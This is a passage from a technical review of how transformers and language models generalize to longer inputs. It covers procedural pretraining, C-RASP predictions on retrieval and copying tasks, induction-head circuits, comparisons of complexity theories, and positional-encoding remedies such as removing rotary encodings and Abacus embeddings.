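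Small amounts of procedural data can also help language models. Jiang and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that they learned text, code and mathematics better when the first 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data was procedural. On one text collection, these models needed only 55% of the usual data to predict text equally well. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025), a 1-billion-parameter model first trained on formal languages needed a third fewer tokens to reach the same performance as without that training. Attention heads the model acquired in this first stage remained crucial for its performance on grammar tests.

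*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) found that a synthetic task helped small language models most when they trained on it before text. The task involved a stack, a list where the last item added is the first to come out. Training on it first took as little as 1% of the training tokens and improved scores by up to 3.9 points on a test that requires combining several facts. The task helped much less when the researchers mixed it into the text, and not at all when it came after pretraining. A similar task about a queue, where the first item in is the first out, did not give the same gains.

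If the stack task only supplied a missing circuit, it should also have helped when it came later. An early circuit may instead affect what the model learns afterward, perhaps because training builds on what the model has already learned. In that case, reusable circuits and easier optimization would be parts of the same explanation.

Jiang and colleagues drew the training and test problems for their algorithmic tasks from the same distribution, so their experiments show where the useful weights are but not whether those weights help with longer problems.

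### Small and large models on graph tasks

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) compares small transformers trained from scratch with a pretrained 11-billion-parameter version of T5. The small transformers had at most 60 million parameters and were trained on either 1,000 or 100,000 examples of each task. T5 was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The last column gives the best earlier result from prompting a large language model.

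| Task | From scratch, 1,000 examples | From scratch, 100,000 examples | T5, 1,000 examples | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether points are connected | 92.9% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 84.9% |
| Find the length of the shortest path | 57.4% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 40.4% |
| Check for a direct connection | 67.6% | 96.1% | 100% | 44.5% |
| Count one point's connections | 31.5% | 91.7% | 68.8% | 29.2% |
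| Count all connections | 100% | 100% | 45.0% | 12.8% |
| Count triangles | 33.4% | 40.5% | 26.0% | 12.7% |

When both models were trained on 1,000 examples, T5 did much better than the small transformer on shortest paths, but the small transformer overtook it after training on 100,000. Sanford and colleagues take T5's success as evidence that this task needs a very large number of parameters. The small transformer's score of 97.2% counts against that, at least for graphs of this size. T5's advantage seems to be that it learns from fewer examples.

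That advantage held for counting one point's connections, but not for counting triangles or all the connections in a graph. After both models trained on 1,000 examples, the small transformer counted all the connections perfectly, while the larger, pretrained T5 was wrong more than half the time. Counting all the connections is in theory one of the easier tasks, since a one-layer transformer can solve it.

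The comparison doesn't isolate pretraining, because T5 has over 180 times as many parameters. It also doesn't test whether the models can handle larger graphs than they trained on. The prompting results come from models of 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

### Explaining success on longer problems

Better input representations can't explain all the extrapolation in these experiments. Pretrained BERT did equally well when the symbols in its problems were arbitrary, and SmolLM improved on larger mazes even though the tokens for the points were new. Both results suggest that pretrained weights elsewhere in the network helped. Better vectors for digits might still have helped SmolLM with long sums, but the researchers did not test those vectors separately.

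Faster training doesn't fully explain the difference either. BERT trained from random weights learned the first six variables completely but still failed on the later ones, so it had reached a different solution from the pretrained model. Speed may still influence which solution a network reaches, as it seems to have done when pretrained BERT learned the chain before it could learn the shortcut. The size of the weights could also matter. Shinnick and colleagues' shuffling test could check this, but neither study of longer problems used it.

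The imitation experiment is the best evidence for reusable circuits, because adding two attention patterns to a randomly initialized network improved its performance on longer chains. But Zhang and colleagues chose patterns that fit the task, and other tasks may need operations that pretraining does not provide. This might explain why pretraining helped BERT here while the fine-tuned LaMDA models still failed at parity on longer bit strings, which have no variable names for heads with these patterns to match.

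All of this evidence concerns modest increases in length. The LEGO tests went at most seven variables beyond the training range, and the small networks in *Extrapolation by Association* rarely succeeded on problems longer than those in their companion tasks. Neither study shows that pretraining would help with problems ten times as long as the training examples.

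## Direct tests of the theories on pretrained models

C-RASP, the counting language behind much of the theory, correctly predicts on which of ten retrieval and copying tasks a fine-tuned GPT-2 can generalize to longer inputs. Its predictions are much less accurate for larger models given the same tasks in a prompt. On a broader set of tasks, neither C-RASP nor any of six other theories predicts the results of prompted models better than guessing that every task is hard.

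### Ten tasks and their programs

Language models often retrieve and copy, such as when they look up a value in a document or repeat a variable name in code. Veitsman and colleagues turned these two operations into ten synthetic tasks. In the six retrieval tasks, the model receives a string and a query token, and has to return the token next to the query in the string. In the string "m k 4 p k 2 r", the token 4 occurs once, with k on its left and p on its right. The token k occurs twice, so a task with k as the query must also specify whether the first or last occurrence counts. In the four copying tasks, the model writes out the whole string, forwards or backwards.

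| Task | Example | Correct answer | C-RASP program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token left or right of the only occurrence | query 4 | k or p | exists |
| Token left or right of the first occurrence | query k | m or 4 | exists |
| Token left or right of the last occurrence | query k | p or 2 | does not exist |
| Copy a string without repeats, forwards or backwards | a b c | a b c or c b a | exists |
| Copy a string with repeats, forwards or backwards | a a b | a a b or b a a | does not exist |

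For a query that occurs once, the program records which pairs of neighboring tokens appear in the string. The pair "4 p" gives the token to the right of 4, and the pair "k 4" gives the token to its left, so neither direction is harder. If the query is k, the record contains both "k 4" and "k 2". The program can still find the first k, because at each position it can check whether the same token came earlier. It cannot check whether a k is the last one, because the computation at each position cannot use later tokens. Finding the token after the last k amounts to the task on which Huang and colleagues' networks failed, where the letters a and b correspond to the two possible neighbors of k and e to everything else.

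Veitsman and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on strings of up to 50 tokens, and the models followed these predictions on strings of up to 150. However, networks with rotary encodings that were trained directly on copying without repeats did not fully generalize to the longer strings. The researchers got perfect results by training networks on retrieval and applying them one token at a time, so a general solution existed, but the networks had not learned it from direct training.

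### Right is easier than left

Veitsman and colleagues then prompted Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, using strings of 10 to 50 tokens and a few solved examples. At every length and with every prompt, every model was better at retrieving the token to the right of a given token than the one to its left, and better at copying forwards than backwards. The gap was smaller in larger models and in those tuned to follow instructions.

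C-RASP does not predict this gap. The gap remained when the prompts contained only solved examples, without words such as "right" or "forward", so the wording of the prompts can't explain it either. Pretraining is a more likely cause. A model learning to predict the next token often benefits from finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it, but it rarely needs to copy what came before.

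The gap also appears in a more practical task. Veitsman and colleagues gave the models invented histories of software changes, with the newest change first. Undoing the changes requires listing them in the same order, and applying them to another version requires listing them in reverse. The Llama models reproduced the original order almost perfectly but did worse in reverse. The Qwen models mostly failed at both, even with five changes.

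The models had difficulty with retrieval in both directions when the query occurred more than once, even retrieval from the first occurrence, which has a C-RASP program and which small networks learn well. Part of the difficulty may have been inferring the task from the prompt, because retrieval accuracy varied a lot between prompts. Accuracy was usually lowest with solved examples alone and highest with a formal statement of the rule and a worked example. A network trained on 100,000 examples of one task doesn't have to infer the task from a prompt, so a prompted model can fail for reasons unrelated to input length.

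### Copying text that repeats itself

Forward copying was nearly perfect up to 50 tokens, even when the strings contained repeats. C-RASP has no program for this task, but the theory concerns strings of any length, and these were short and varied. If the 50 symbols are drawn at random from the 62 upper- and lowercase letters and digits, about 20 pairs of positions hold the same symbol, but on average only 0.3 pairs also match in the symbol before it. A model that matches two tokens of context instead of one can therefore find the correct next token in most of these strings.

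Longer and more repetitive text is harder for models to copy. Veitsman and colleagues generated 1,500 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a scrambled Latin filler text, and repeated some of the words and sentences. Each paragraph had about 500 tokens but only about 70 different ones. Nearly half of those were ambiguous, meaning that different tokens followed them in different places. In one paragraph, "magnam" was sometimes followed by "velit" and sometimes by a full stop. One model copied the text correctly up to a "magnam" that should have ended the sentence, then wrote "velit" and repeated part of the passage.

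In every model, almost all the errors began at an ambiguous token. This suggests that the models copy by matching context, as an induction head does, and sometimes follow the wrong match. The result is weaker evidence for C-RASP, since any method that relies on nearby context would tend to fail in the same places. The researchers also examined only copies close to the right length and did not measure how often a copy was perfect. In a separate check, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B perfectly copied 500 passages of similar length from recent research papers. Those passages must also have contained many repeated words, so a repeated token seems to cause errors only when the surrounding text doesn't show which occurrence is the right one.

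Newer models have the same weakness. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000. They built some of the strings by repeatedly doubling a short one with a symbol between the copies, so that 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. All the models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones. The models also made mistakes when converting lists of measurements, some of them from regular waves, into Python code.

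To test whether repetition was responsible, Wen and colleagues kept the length at 1,000 and changed how repetitive the strings were. Each string began as a block of 4 to 10 symbols repeated many times, and the researchers then flipped some symbols at random. The fewer blocks they disturbed, the less accurately three frontier models copied the string. Repetition gives a model that matches context more places to confuse, although a person would expect a perfectly regular string to be the easiest to copy because it is the easiest to describe. Even a random string of 1,000 zeros and ones typically repeats some stretch of about 18 digits, so two tokens of context are far too few to identify a position in the string.

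Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to copy two-symbol strings, and it still failed. Pretrained models therefore do have the copying weakness that C-RASP predicts, but the length at which it appears depends heavily on the text. On varied strings, it may not appear at 50 tokens or even at 500.

### Fine-tuning brings the predictions back

Because the theory concerns training rather than prompting, Veitsman and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each of the ten tasks, using sequences of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on sequences of 101 to 200. They shifted the training examples to random positions so that training covered every positional vector needed in the tests. In the longer retrieval tests, every occurrence of the query was in the first half of the string, so the model could not succeed by checking only recent tokens.

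The results matched C-RASP's predictions on all ten tasks. On longer inputs, the model was perfect in the six tasks that have C-RASP programs and made errors in the other four. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. The model had been poor at retrieval from the first occurrence when prompted, but it could learn this fully with further training. It still could not reliably find the last occurrence.

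This is the strongest evidence that the theory applies to a pretrained model, but it comes from a favorable case. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, which is one of the designs Huang and colleagues' theorem covers. The researchers fine-tuned only this model and reported only runs in which the training error reached zero. In the copying tasks, the 100 tokens included both the string and its copy, so the training strings had at most about 50 tokens. Success also required perfect accuracy, and C-RASP predicted which tasks would have errors but not how many. This strict standard may be why the result differs from the one in *Extrapolation by Association*, where SmolLM extrapolated well on copying, since a model can do well without copying every string correctly.

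### Two circuits for copying

The left-right gap in prompted models can be traced to particular attention heads. Induction heads depend on a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token at each position. In the string "m k 4 p", the record at 4 is k. When 4 appears again, another kind of head, which Veitsman and colleagues call an anti-induction head, can find the earlier 4 and copy its record to retrieve k. Both circuits use the same record but need different heads to read it, so a model that can copy in one direction may not be able to copy in the other.

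The researchers disabled each circuit separately in models that were copying short strings of letters without repeats. They disabled induction by removing the record of the previous token from the information that later heads search, and anti-induction by removing it from the information that later heads copy. In pretrained models, disabling induction ruined forward copying and disabling anti-induction ruined backward copying, but each change hardly affected the other task. After fine-tuning, disabling the circuit that a task needed reduced accuracy to zero, and disabling the other made no difference.

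Fine-tuning on forward copying strengthened the induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. This explains how training could close the gap and shows that a mechanism from small-model research helps pretrained models copy, at least on short strings without repeats. The experiment does not establish why pretraining favored induction, because the researchers did not examine the pretraining text.

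### A limit on the number of outputs

A different theory attributes copying failures to the limited precision of a network's numbers. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, start from the fact that a model that always picks its most likely next token gives one output for each prompt. If the model cannot distinguish two prompts, it gives the same output for both. The number of different outputs is therefore at most

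(1 + 2r/ε)^(d·m),

where m is the number of vectors in the prompt, d is the number of entries in each vector, r is the largest size an entry can have, and ε is the smallest difference the model can register. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ sequences of length n. This number eventually exceeds the number of possible outputs, so a prompt of fixed length cannot produce most long sequences.

To test the bound, Meyer and colleagues froze pretrained models and searched for up to five prompt vectors that would make a model produce a given text exactly. As predicted, success was high up to a certain text length and then fell quickly, and this length grew in proportion to the number of vectors. For seven models on natural text, the most refined version of the bound allowed about 5 to 11 times as much text per vector as the models produced.

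They also fine-tuned pretrained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short strings and collapsed beyond a length that differed between models. Meyer and colleagues connect this collapse to a second bound, which covers prompts of any length but grows exponentially with the number of entries in each vector. For a model with 500 entries per vector, the bound would allow more than 2⁴⁹⁰ tokens even on very pessimistic assumptions about precision, so it can't explain a collapse within the model's ordinary context length. More likely, the models learned a way of copying that worked only near the training lengths, as the fine-tuned GPT-2 did.

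### Seven theories on nineteen tasks

Altabaa and colleagues looked beyond retrieval, copying and C-RASP, comparing the predictions of seven theories on 19 tasks, including parity, majority, binary addition, matching brackets and finding paths in graphs. They used each theory to classify the tasks as easy or hard for a transformer that answers in a single pass, and filled gaps in the literature with their own proofs.

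They trained small transformers to see which tasks the models could learn at a given length. Separately, they trained small transformers on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, where size is, for example, the number of bits in a string or points in a graph. They also prompted GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with three solved examples, with reasoning turned off so that the models answered without writing intermediate steps. A task counted as easy for pretrained models if at least one of the five scored 90% or more at size 128, after correction for guessing.

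The table shows how many of each theory's predictions were right. The last row shows how many times a guess of "hard" would have been right.

| Theory | Main idea | Small models, same length | Small models, longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head picks one earlier token | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Each head picks one token anywhere | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
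| TC⁰ | Circuits that can compare sums | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Counts over earlier tokens | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | Machines that exchange messages | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | Little information passes along the input | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Effect of changing one bit | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | No theory | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

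C-RASP clearly helps predict how small networks perform, beating the constant guess by five tasks at the training length and three on longer inputs. On pretrained models, C-RASP and every other theory do worse than the guess. The only tasks that any pretrained model solved at size 128 were checking whether every bit in a string is 1 and whether a graph contains a particular connection.

The low scores are partly due to the test. In the four bracket tasks, the model had to list every token that could legally come next after each prefix of the string. A string with 128 pairs of brackets requires 257 such lists, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, a model would need about 99.96% of its lists to be correct to get 90% of the answers right. C-RASP classified three of these tasks as easy, but failures on such a demanding format are weak evidence against it.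 Without the bracket tasks, C-RASP and the constant guess both get 11 of 13 right, so C-RASP still has no advantage. With only two successes among the 13 tasks, though, this set can hardly distinguish a good theory from one that predicts failure too often.

The grades for small models have a different weakness because they depend on the best of many runs. Altabaa and colleagues trained three network sizes with nine positional encodings, using five random seeds for each combination. They graded a task as easy on longer inputs if any of these 135 runs succeeded, and for one bracket task only one did. A grade of "easy" therefore shows that training can find a general solution, but is little evidence of how often it will.

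### Where small models do better

All five pretrained models failed at some tasks that small transformers learned, including majority, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has more 0s or 1s. The small transformers generalized to strings eight times as long as those in training, while the pretrained models had some success only on short strings. In a random string of 128 bits, the number of 1s is usually within about six of 64, so a rough estimate of which digit is more common is often wrong. A network trained on thousands of examples can learn to compare the two counts precisely, but the pretrained models got only three examples, and nothing in pretraining would have required such precision.

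They also failed at indexing, which means reporting the symbol at a given position. The small networks received each position as its own token and saw many training examples, so they could learn which token went with which place. In a prompt, the position is an ordinary number, such as 87, and the model has to find the 87th of 128 symbols. A person could easily do this by counting the symbols one at a time.

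Looking up a connection in a graph gave the opposite result. Pretrained models solved the task, but small networks trained with feedback only on the final answer failed even at the smallest size. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list of connections and gave feedback on every connection, small networks learned the task at every size up to 256 except 128, where the best run narrowly missed the threshold. One configuration also generalized from size 32 to size 256. The original failure was therefore a problem with training. Pretrained models have probably already learned to find matching text, so they don't need to learn this from yes-or-no answers.

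C-RASP's correct predictions can have the same problem. It predicts that parity is hard because no C-RASP program computes it at every length. But Altabaa and colleagues' networks reached only 50% to 59% accuracy on their own training data at a length of eight bits, where only 256 strings exist, so their failure had nothing to do with long strings. Hahn and Rofin's networks learned parity on 25 bits, so a different training setup might have succeeded here too. Pretrained models also fail at parity, as LaMDA did after fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that they fail for the same reason.

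### How much information has to pass

*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) proposed the BAPO theory, which is meant to capture a limit on large language models in particular. According to Altabaa and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original theory, a task is easy under this theory if, wherever an input is split into a beginning and an end, the answer can always be computed from the end, a short summary of the beginning, and a few tokens selected from the beginning. Neither the length of the summary nor the number of tokens may grow with the length of the input.

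BAPO predicts that parity and indexing are easy and majority is hard. For parity, a one-bit summary is enough, as in the example of Alice and Bob. For indexing, the question comes at the end of the input, so attention can select the one token that matters. For majority, the summary has to contain a count, and larger counts take more bits.

Pretrained models failed at all three. BAPO correctly predicted the failure on majority, but limited bandwidth may not be the reason for it, since small transformers with much less capacity learned the task. An attention head can average over the whole string, while BAPO only allows it to select a few tokens. The prediction for parity was wrong because BAPO doesn't limit the computation on either side of the split or account for training. It therefore classifies a task as easy when little information has to cross the split, even if no network learns to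 do it. Unlike C-RASP, BAPO also has no theorem connecting it to transformers.

### GPT-5 with reasoning on

The theories in this comparison cover only a single pass, so Altabaa and colleagues repeated the tests on GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning. With the same prompts, it now solved most of the tasks up to size 128. The exceptions were the bracket tasks, binary addition, and a task that required looking up three positions and checking whether all three held a 1.

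Some of these failures may have causes other than the difficulty of the task. The researchers suspect that the answer format caused the failures on brackets. In binary addition, GPT-5 ran out of space before giving an answer in 3% to 25% of responses, depending on how the problem was written. Excluding those responses would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some sizes, but it would not have changed any of the grades.

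The comparison is useful because the model and prompts were the same. GPT-5 evidently understood most of the tasks and could carry out a suitable procedure, so it failed without reasoning mainly because it couldn't do the work in one pass. Predictions of what GPT-5 could do in practice, if based on the single-pass results, would have been wrong for most of these tasks.

### Finding the latest occurrence

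The two main studies appear to disagree about one task, which Altabaa and colleagues call one-hop induction. The model takes the last symbol in a string, finds its most recent earlier occurrence, and returns the symbol after it. This is the same task as retrieving the token to the right of the last occurrence. It has no C-RASP program, and the fine-tuned GPT-2 failed to generalize to longer inputs. But small transformers trained on strings of up to 32 symbols generalized to 256 symbols in 5 of the 27 combinations of network size and positional encoding.

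Altabaa and colleagues argue that C-RASP gets this wrong because it leaves out content-dependent attention, the ability to choose where to attend by comparing tokens. They prove that, for one family of lookup tasks, the size of the necessary C-RASP program grows exponentially with the number of bits in each key, while the width needed by a single ordinary attention head grows only linearly. However, their one-hop task has only four symbols, so a C-RASP program can check every possible pair, as it does for a query that occurs once, but it can't pick the latest match.

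Some positional encodings could supply what is missing by lowering the attention score of distant tokens, so that the nearest of several matching tokens gets the most weight. GPT-2's separate position vectors have no such built-in preference, and Huang and colleagues' theorem does not cover encodings that do. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, the encodings that worked on this task were relative. But a relative encoding is not enough by itself, since Veitsman and colleagues' small networks failed on the same task with rotary encodings, which are also relative.

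Another possible explanation is that the test strings allowed a shortcut. In the one-hop task, each symbol was chosen at random from the three that differed from the one before it, so the previous occurrence of the last symbol is on average only four positions back, however long the string is. The chance that it is more than k positions back is (2/3)^(k−1), or about 6% for k = 8 and less than 0.1% for k = 20. A network that searched only the last eight positions would therefore pass the 90% threshold at every length. The extended version of C-RASP can look back a fixed number of tokens, so it has a program for this shortcut but not for the full task.

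GPT-2 could not have used the shortcut on its longer test strings, because every occurrence of the query was in the first half and even the latest was at least about 50 tokens back. Both results could therefore be correct if some small networks learned to find a nearby match and GPT-2 did not learn to find a distant one reliably. To separate the effect of encoding from that of distance, researchers would have to test the five successful combinations on strings where the latest occurrence is far away.

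There is clearer evidence that encoding matters for copying. With a rotary encoding, copying a longer string means looking back a longer distance. Wen and colleagues gave each token a row and a column, starting a new row at each line break. If the input and the copy are on separate lines, matching tokens are always the same number of columns apart. After training from scratch on strings of two symbols, one-layer transformers with this encoding perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times as long. C-RASP has no program for copying such strings, so the limit it describes depends on the encoding. Without line breaks to mark the rows, the networks no longer generalized to longer strings.

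## Remedies found on small models and tried on language models

Remedies found on small networks have had mixed results on language models. Removing positional encodings, especially late in training, helps language models find information in texts longer than those they trained on. Number formats designed for small networks made an 8-billion-parameter model worse when researchers introduced them during fine-tuning. Repeating the same layers lets small networks solve mazes far larger than those they trained on. In language models, it has the weaker effect of raising scores on reasoning tests.

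### Removing the positional encoding

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained networks of about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including addition, sorting, copying and parity. On most tasks, the training problems had lengths up to 20 and the test problems up to 40. The researchers compared four positional encodings with using none, and the networks without one had the best average rank on longer problems. The encoding used in T5, which adds a learned number to each attention score according to the distance between the tokens, was close behind. Rotary encodings, which many language models use, did poorly. Because these results are rankings, a method could come first on a task it mostly failed.

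A network without positional encodings can still compute each token's position, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Suppose a head attends equally to all of these, and the marker at the start of the sequence has the value 1 while every other token has 0. The average is 1/4 at the fourth position and 1/10 at the tenth. The next part of the layer can turn this fraction into a position number, and later layers can compare two such numbers to get a distance. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist. The attention patterns of the networks they trained without positional encodings most resembled those of networks with T5's encoding.

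Unlike Kazemnejad and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that networks with separate position vectors did better than networks with no position encoding on several tasks, including one that requires an induction head. They attribute the difference to training. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained their networks only on the first positions, so the encodings of later positions did not appear until test time. Huang and colleagues shifted their training examples to cover every position.

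Kazemnejad and colleagues also pretrained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on code. One used rotary positional encodings, one used ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens, and one used no positional encoding. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the earlier synthetic tasks. In this preliminary test all three performed identically, probably because pretraining had used sequences of 1,024 tokens, much longer than any of the problems.

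The encodings did matter on text longer than 1,024 tokens. The table gives each model's perplexity on the last tokens of files 1,500 to 1,750 tokens long, with different amounts of the preceding text as input. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

| Encoding | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 1,200 tokens | 1,400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
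| None | 2.62 | 2.19 | 2.16 | 2.12 |
| ALiBi | 2.62 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.31 |
| Rotary | 2.58 | 2.15 | 2.75 | 251.68 |

The rotary model performed poorly soon after its training length. The model without position encodings kept improving with more context, but only up to a point. On files of 1,750 to 2,000 tokens, its perplexity rose from 2.40 with 1,400 tokens of context to 4.58 with 1,600. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports a similar result for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, where leaving out the encoding reduced the errors beyond the training length but did not eliminate them.

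### Dropping the encoding late in training

Leaving out positional encodings also has a drawback that the small networks could hardly have revealed, because most of them fitted their training lengths almost perfectly with any encoding. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' larger models, the rotary version had 1% to 3% lower perplexity than the version without encodings at every context length up to 1,024, for files of up to 2,000 tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues treat the two as equal within that range. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues found a consistent gap in the same direction when they trained half-billion-parameter models on 16 billion tokens (*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, 2025).

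Gelberg and colleagues trace the gap to the start of training. If every token in a sequence is the same, a network without positional encodings cannot distinguish positions. Every head attends equally to all tokens, and training gets no signal about how to change that. Real text is varied, but the token vectors start as small random numbers, so they are all nearly alike. Gelberg and colleagues prove that attention therefore stays close to uniform through all the layers, and that useful patterns, such as attending to the previous token, can develop only slowly. From the start of training, rotary encodings make attention depend on the distance between tokens, even identical ones.

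Their solution is to train with rotary position encodings and then remove them. They took a model that had trained on 14 billion tokens, deleted the encodings from every layer, and continued training on the last 2 billion tokens at the original sequence length. The model ended with the same perplexity as one that kept its encodings throughout. They then hid short facts in text twice as long as the training sequences and asked the models to retrieve them.

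| Model | Facts for several keys | Fact for one key | All facts for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary throughout | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rotary, rescaled for longer text | 21.1% | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| No encoding throughout | 9.2% | 36.2% | 21.4% |
| Rotary in some layers only | 5.2% | 25.6% | 20.6% |
| Rotary, removed near the end | 28.0% | 41.6% | 23.3% |

Removing rotary encodings late did best on all three tests, and using them in only some layers did no better than leaving them out from the start. But the inputs were only twice the training length, and even the best model failed more often than it succeeded.

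The rescaled model in the table represents the usual way of extending a language model to longer text. A rotary encoding turns parts of each token's vector by an angle that grows with the token's position, some parts quickly and some slowly. The slow parts don't complete a full turn within the training length, so longer text produces angles that did not occur in training. Rescaling slows these parts further to keep the angles within the range seen in training. However, the attention heads that search for matching content rely mostly on the slow parts, so rescaling disrupts these heads, especially over long distances. In Gelberg and colleagues' tests, a popular rescaling method called YaRN performed much like cutting the text to the training length. Perplexity stayed low, but the model could not retrieve facts from far back in the text.

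The method also works on existing models. Gelberg and colleagues removed the encodings from SmolLM-360M, the model that *Extrapolation by Association* fine-tuned on sums and mazes. After less than 5 billion tokens of further training, the model recovered over 95% of its performance on standard tests. With more training, it found a hidden fact in long text 74.9% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the original model with YaRN. The method also raised Llama2-7B's average score on three long-document tasks from 20.0 to 26.1. The best rescaling method reached 21.9. The rescaled models had no further training, which may account for part of the difference. Further training can't explain the results in the table, because every model there trained on the same number of tokens.

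A modified version of the remedy worked on language models, but for a different kind of problem. Finding a fact in a long document requires attention to work over long distances. Adding 40-digit numbers after training on 20-digit numbers requires this too, but the model must also carry out more steps than it did in training. Better retrieval doesn't show that removing the positional encoding helps a model carry out those extra steps.

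### Giving each digit its place

Index hints, the letters that mark matching digits in a sum, let small networks extrapolate but double the length of every answer. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues put the same information into the positional encoding in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024). Their Abacus embeddings give each digit a learned vector for its place within its own number. When the digits are written in reverse order, the ones digits of both numbers and the answer share one vector, the tens digits share another, and so on.

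McLeish and colleagues also trained the vectors for later places by starting the count at a random value between 1 and 100, so that a number's digits might have places 63, 64 and 65. In testing, the count always starts at 1. A 20-digit training number whose count starts at 100 ends at place 119, so the method should work for numbers of up to about that many digits, and the networks did add numbers of up to 120 digits. Adding longer numbers requires a wider range of starting values.

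With Abacus embeddings, a standard transformer trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits got 92.9% of sums right on longer numbers of up to 100 digits. Changes to the architecture raised this to 99.1%. Both figures are averages over three training runs, each taking one day on a single GPU. The earlier networks with index hints had to be trained on numbers of up to 40 digits to reach 100 digits, and only the best runs did so.

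Abacus embeddings encode each digit's place in its number, which helps networks compare longer numbers but not keep track of more numbers. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, networks with Abacus embeddings sorted 68.6% of the lists correctly, compared with 55.3% for networks with a general relative encoding. When the lists grew to 30 numbers instead, the Abacus networks sorted 9.7% correctly, compared with 21.4% for the relative encoding.

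Language models seem to have the problem that Abacus embeddings address. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Number Cookbook*, tested models on 41 simple number tasks, including finding a particular digit of a long number. In numbers of 61 to 100 digits, OpenAI's GPT-4o found the right digit only about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy at adding whole numbers fell from almost 100% for numbers of up to 4 digits to about 15% for those of 15 to 20 digits.

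In the first tests, on models trained from scratch, most of the known remedies worked. Networks with ALiBi or no positional encoding extrapolated better than those with rotary encodings, and single-digit tokens worked better than longer ones. Reversing the digits or padding numbers with zeros helped with addition, though doing both was no better than doing one. Index hints did not help in this setup, so that remedy was unreliable even among small networks.

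Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of all the tasks. Without any special format, 800 training steps improved the model greatly, and it matched or beat GPT-4o on some tasks, such as adding decimals, but it improved little on tasks about individual digits. When they also changed the positional encoding, the tokens or the number format, accuracy dropped substantially, and no combination of settings they tried did as well as fine-tuning without these changes. Their explanation is that the changes disrupted what the model had already learned. This fits what happened when Nogueira and colleagues had T5 write its answers in reverse.

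Gelberg and colleagues also changed the encoding of trained models, but they succeeded, perhaps because of the training that followed. They continued pretraining on billions of tokens of general text, so the model could relearn whatever depended on the old encoding. Yang and colleagues trained only on number problems. A remedy that fails during fine-tuning might therefore still work with more retraining, or if used from the start of pretraining.

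Abacus embeddings would be awkward to use in a language model. They count digits from the start of each number, which lines up place values correctly only if the numbers are reversed. In 258 + 46, written normally, the 2 and the 4 would share a vector, although the 2 stands for hundreds and the 4 for tens. Counting from the right would fix the inputs, but a model that writes from left to right would need the length of its answer before it wrote the first digit. Tokens of several digits would also need a different scheme, since each covers several places. McLeish and colleagues combined their embeddings with rotary encodings and improved addition, but they acknowledge that they did not test natural language tasks.

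### Running the same layers more times

An ordinary network does the same amount of computation on a small maze as on a large one. A recurrent network can instead apply one block of layers repeatedly, with the same weights each time, and a researcher can run it for longer on harder problems. (Letting a language model write out its reasoning is another way to add computation.) In symbols, the network computes

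f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x))),

where p turns the problem x into an internal representation, r is the repeated block, rᵐ means applying it m times, and h reads off the answer.

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained such networks on 32-bit strings to compute prefix sums, the same running parities that LaMDA wrote in its scratchpads. On 40-bit strings, networks that ran for about as many iterations as in training got only 25% to 35% right, little better than ordinary networks of the same depth. With extra iterations, they exceeded 90%. One network's intermediate outputs settled for the early bits first, then for later ones. A block that extends the correct part of the answer by four bits per iteration would need 8 iterations for 32 bits and 10 for 40.

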